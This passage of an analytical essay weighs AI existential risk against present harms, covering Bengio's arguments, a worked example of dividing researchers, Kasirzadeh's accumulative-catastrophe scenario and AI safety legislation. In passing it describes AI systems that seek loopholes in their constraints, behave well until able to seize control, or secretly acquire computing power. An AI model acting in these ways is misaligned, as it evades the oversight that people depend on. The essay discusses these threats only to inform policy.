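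He rejects the argument that companies will build safe AI because customers want it. He says that profit and safety can conflict, as they did for fossil fuel companies and for the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. He also thinks good intentions may not be enough. Developers can give a system a goal and an approximate description of what it must not do. If the system can't easily reach the goal without doing something the description might forbid, it has a reason to look for an interpretation that permits that action, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in a tax code. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but developers might not get many chances to correct a superintelligence.

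He is more modest about numbers than some critics assume. He says that surveys of experts shouldn't drive policy on their own, but that the experts' intuitions carry some information, much like economists' long-range predictions. The comparison is generous to the AI experts, because economists eventually find out whether they were right. He argues more convincingly that a government that waits until it is sure may start too late, because laws and treaties can take years or decades and nobody knows when AI will match human experts. He conceded in 2024 that chatbots could not reason or plan as well as people, but that is a weaker reason for waiting now, after rapid progress that most forecasters underestimated.

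People also asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because they said it drew attention away from human rights violations, a complaint *Nature*'s editors had made the year before. He replied that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of children in forced labour. In his view, people worried about either kind of harm want governments to oversee AI companies, and their quarrels help the companies that want no oversight. The survey experiments on extinction headlines give him some support, though they didn't test how institutions divide their money and time.

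Bengio has since put more emphasis on a technical proposal. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he suggests first building non-agentic AI, which doesn't pursue goals of its own, and using it as a step towards safe agents. He also says he had known the arguments about risk for years but took them seriously only when he began to think about the future of his children and grandchild. This motive is closer to Scheffler's account of why people need others to survive them than to Bostrom's calculations.

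### Dividing 100 researchers

Studying the risk uses people and money that could go to reducing present harms, so the burden of proof doesn't settle how much of each the risk should get. The usual economic answer relies on *marginal returns*, the good that one more person or dollar would do. The first few researchers on a neglected problem can choose its easiest and most important parts, but the thousandth has to look for something the others missed.

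Here is an invented example. A government has 100 researchers to divide between existential risk from AI and present harms, and the benefit from each cause grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it. The government gives existential risk a weight of 3 and present harms a weight of 1. The weights combine how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much research can reduce it. If *x* researchers work on existential risk, the total benefit is

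3 ln *x* + 1 ln(100 − *x*).

One more researcher adds roughly the weight of the cause divided by the number already working on it. The split is best when a move in either direction would gain nothing, and this happens at 75 and 25, because 3 ÷ 75 = 1 ÷ 25. Now suppose that a critic persuades the government that the probability of catastrophe is half what it thought. The first weight drops to 1.5 and the best split becomes 60 to 40. Larger doubts have larger effects:

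| Weight of existential risk | Researchers on existential risk | Researchers on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 23 | 77 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 97 |

Doubt therefore moves some researchers from one cause to the other but leaves some working on each, even when two estimates differ a hundredfold. This result comes partly from the logarithm, which makes the first researcher on any cause immensely valuable. If benefits grew with the square root of the number of researchers, the same weights would give a split of 90 to 10, and halving the first weight would change it to 69 to 31.

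If every researcher did as much good as the one before, the government should put all 100 on the cause with the larger weight. Lowering the first weight from 3 to 1.5 would then change nothing, but lowering it to 0.9 would move all 100 to the other cause. Splitting the researchers also fails when a project needs a minimum number to work. If neither cause gets results with fewer than 60 researchers, an even split achieves nothing.

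The example describes how a whole society should divide its effort, but an individual's choice also depends on what others are already doing and on the individual's skills. If 80 researchers already work on existential risk and 10 on present harms, then with the original weights the remaining 10 should all work on present harms. A lawyer who specialises in housing discrimination would probably accomplish little in an alignment laboratory. If safety research sped up the race to build dangerous systems, as some critics fear, its weight could be negative, in which case nobody should do it.

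Very large stakes cause a more serious problem. Suppose a longtermist counts future lives and gives existential risk a weight of a million. The formula then assigns one ten-thousandth of a researcher to present harms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to this kind of weighting on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They accept that work on present harms and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they think genuine dialogue is impossible while one side multiplies by vast numbers of future people, because its calculation will override any concern the other side raises.

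Loi and his co-authors are right about calculations like Bostrom's, but their objection doesn't apply to people who, like Gowers, worry about AI for the sake of those alive now. They also say that a cost-benefit analysis leaves out rights. If an agency has wrongly cut off a family's benefits, it owes them the money even if its staff could do more good elsewhere. A government can fulfill such duties first and then use marginal returns to divide its remaining effort, although people will disagree about how much the duties require.

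### Work that serves both concerns

Some researchers think the division is less sharp than the example assumes. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that it is a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. Research directions, policies and collaborations established now could strongly influence what happens later, so people who worry about the distant future should care about them. People who work on privacy or bias could in turn benefit from the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have also become confusing, because some "long-term" warnings now concern the next few years. Hubinger, for example, warned of extinction within ten years, and many of today's court cases on biased algorithms may still be running during that time.

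Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest borrowing companies' risk management methods. They chart each risk by its likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is almost certain but has less impact overall. The response to each risk should be proportionate to its level, and the responses should fit together. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a time when its business model may no longer be viable.

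A company can respond to a risk in four ways: tolerate it, treat it by making it smaller, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. So someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still decide to tolerate it for now. A company can transfer a risk by buying insurance, but humanity has nobody to transfer the risk of extinction to.

A chart of this kind is helpful because two people can place runaway AI in the corner for unlikely disasters without agreeing on a number. Their agreement may be shallow, though, because "low" could mean one in ten or one in a million, and as the example of research and restriction shows, the right response may be different for each. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse the exercise. Emily Bender has said that people concerned about extinction are not natural allies of those who work on present harms, and Gebru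 and Torres link longtermism to eugenics. Critics who think that discussing the risk at all gives power to the wrong people would see including it in a chart as conceding too much.

Such critics might still agree to a particular law. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, propose that the two camps seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for when people agree on what to do but for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible examples. A campaigner against discrimination and a researcher who fears a loss of control can both want outsiders to inspect a company's systems.

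### A catastrophe made of smaller harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects the two concerns more closely. She contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligence destroys or permanently disables humanity in one abrupt event, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

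Her main scenario takes place in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals can break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and because nobody trusts official information, governments can't restore order or work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single system in this story is superintelligent or has the goal of harming humanity.

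One objection to the accumulative route is that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere within months. Covid is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Another objection is that such a process is too complex to predict. She answers that this is a reason to monitor it and build simulations. She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, but doesn't estimate the probability of either. The scenario deserves study under Price's rule, and the doubts about forecasting a takeover by superintelligence apply to it as well.

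If Kasirzadeh is right, work on present harms does more good than it did in the example of the 100 researchers. Suppose a third of the weight of existential risk comes from the accumulative route, and that the way to reduce it is to work on surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. One unit of weight then moves from existential risk to present harms, so both have a weight of 2 and the researchers should divide equally. Kasirzadeh calls for equal attention to the two routes, but her argument supports giving the neglected route more attention better than it supports any exact share.

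The two routes also need different kinds of oversight. For the decisive route, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring like that used to limit nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she wants many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when looking for threats to the whole banking system.

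Some present harms do not fit into this picture. A wrongful arrest matters to the person arrested even if it brings society no closer to collapse. Defending work on wrongful arrests only as a way to prevent extinction would repeat the mistake Whittaker complained about, of taking harm seriously only once it threatens everyone.

### Policies for almost any level of risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Reporting burdens companies less than a limit on what they may build. The reports can help others guard against the same security failures even if the risk of extinction is negligible, and they might reveal early signs of a loss of control if the risk is high. They would also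 supply some of the evidence that forecasters lack, so people who disagree about the risk have a common reason to want them.

Reporting would do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's algorithm, and it would give no warning of a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to seize control. But its political prospects are good. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, although the US federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI.

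The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, goes much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Evaluators and liability are useful across a wide range of risk estimates, since both could also reduce ordinary accidents. A limit on capability growth is much harder to justify if the risk is negligible, because it could delay cures and other benefits for nothing. Its supporters need to show that the risk is substantial, that the limit would reduce it, and that less careful developers elsewhere wouldn't take the lead.

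They also need a way to measure what they want to limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that nobody had yet developed metrics for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and that doing so would take years. It was especially worried that Congress might cancel state laws quickly and leave the slower work of creating tests and qualified assessors until later. California's rule that companies report incidents could then end before any federal system was ready to replace it.

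People also disagree about how much harm should justify blocking a model. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the bill could make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Extinction would far exceed these thresholds, so for existential risk the important question is how strong the evidence must be that a model poses the threat.

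Legislators can partly answer this by giving a regulator the power to impose a limit before deciding whether one is needed. An unused power has few drawbacks, and laws take so long to pass that there is a good case for granting it before the evidence is clear. The law could allow a limit only after specified events, such as an AI system secretly acquiring large amounts of computing power. Sceptics who expect no such event would have little reason to object, unless they distrust the regulator. Officials would need to be able to measure whether the conditions had been met, so developing the missing tests is worth funding even if the risk turns out to be small.
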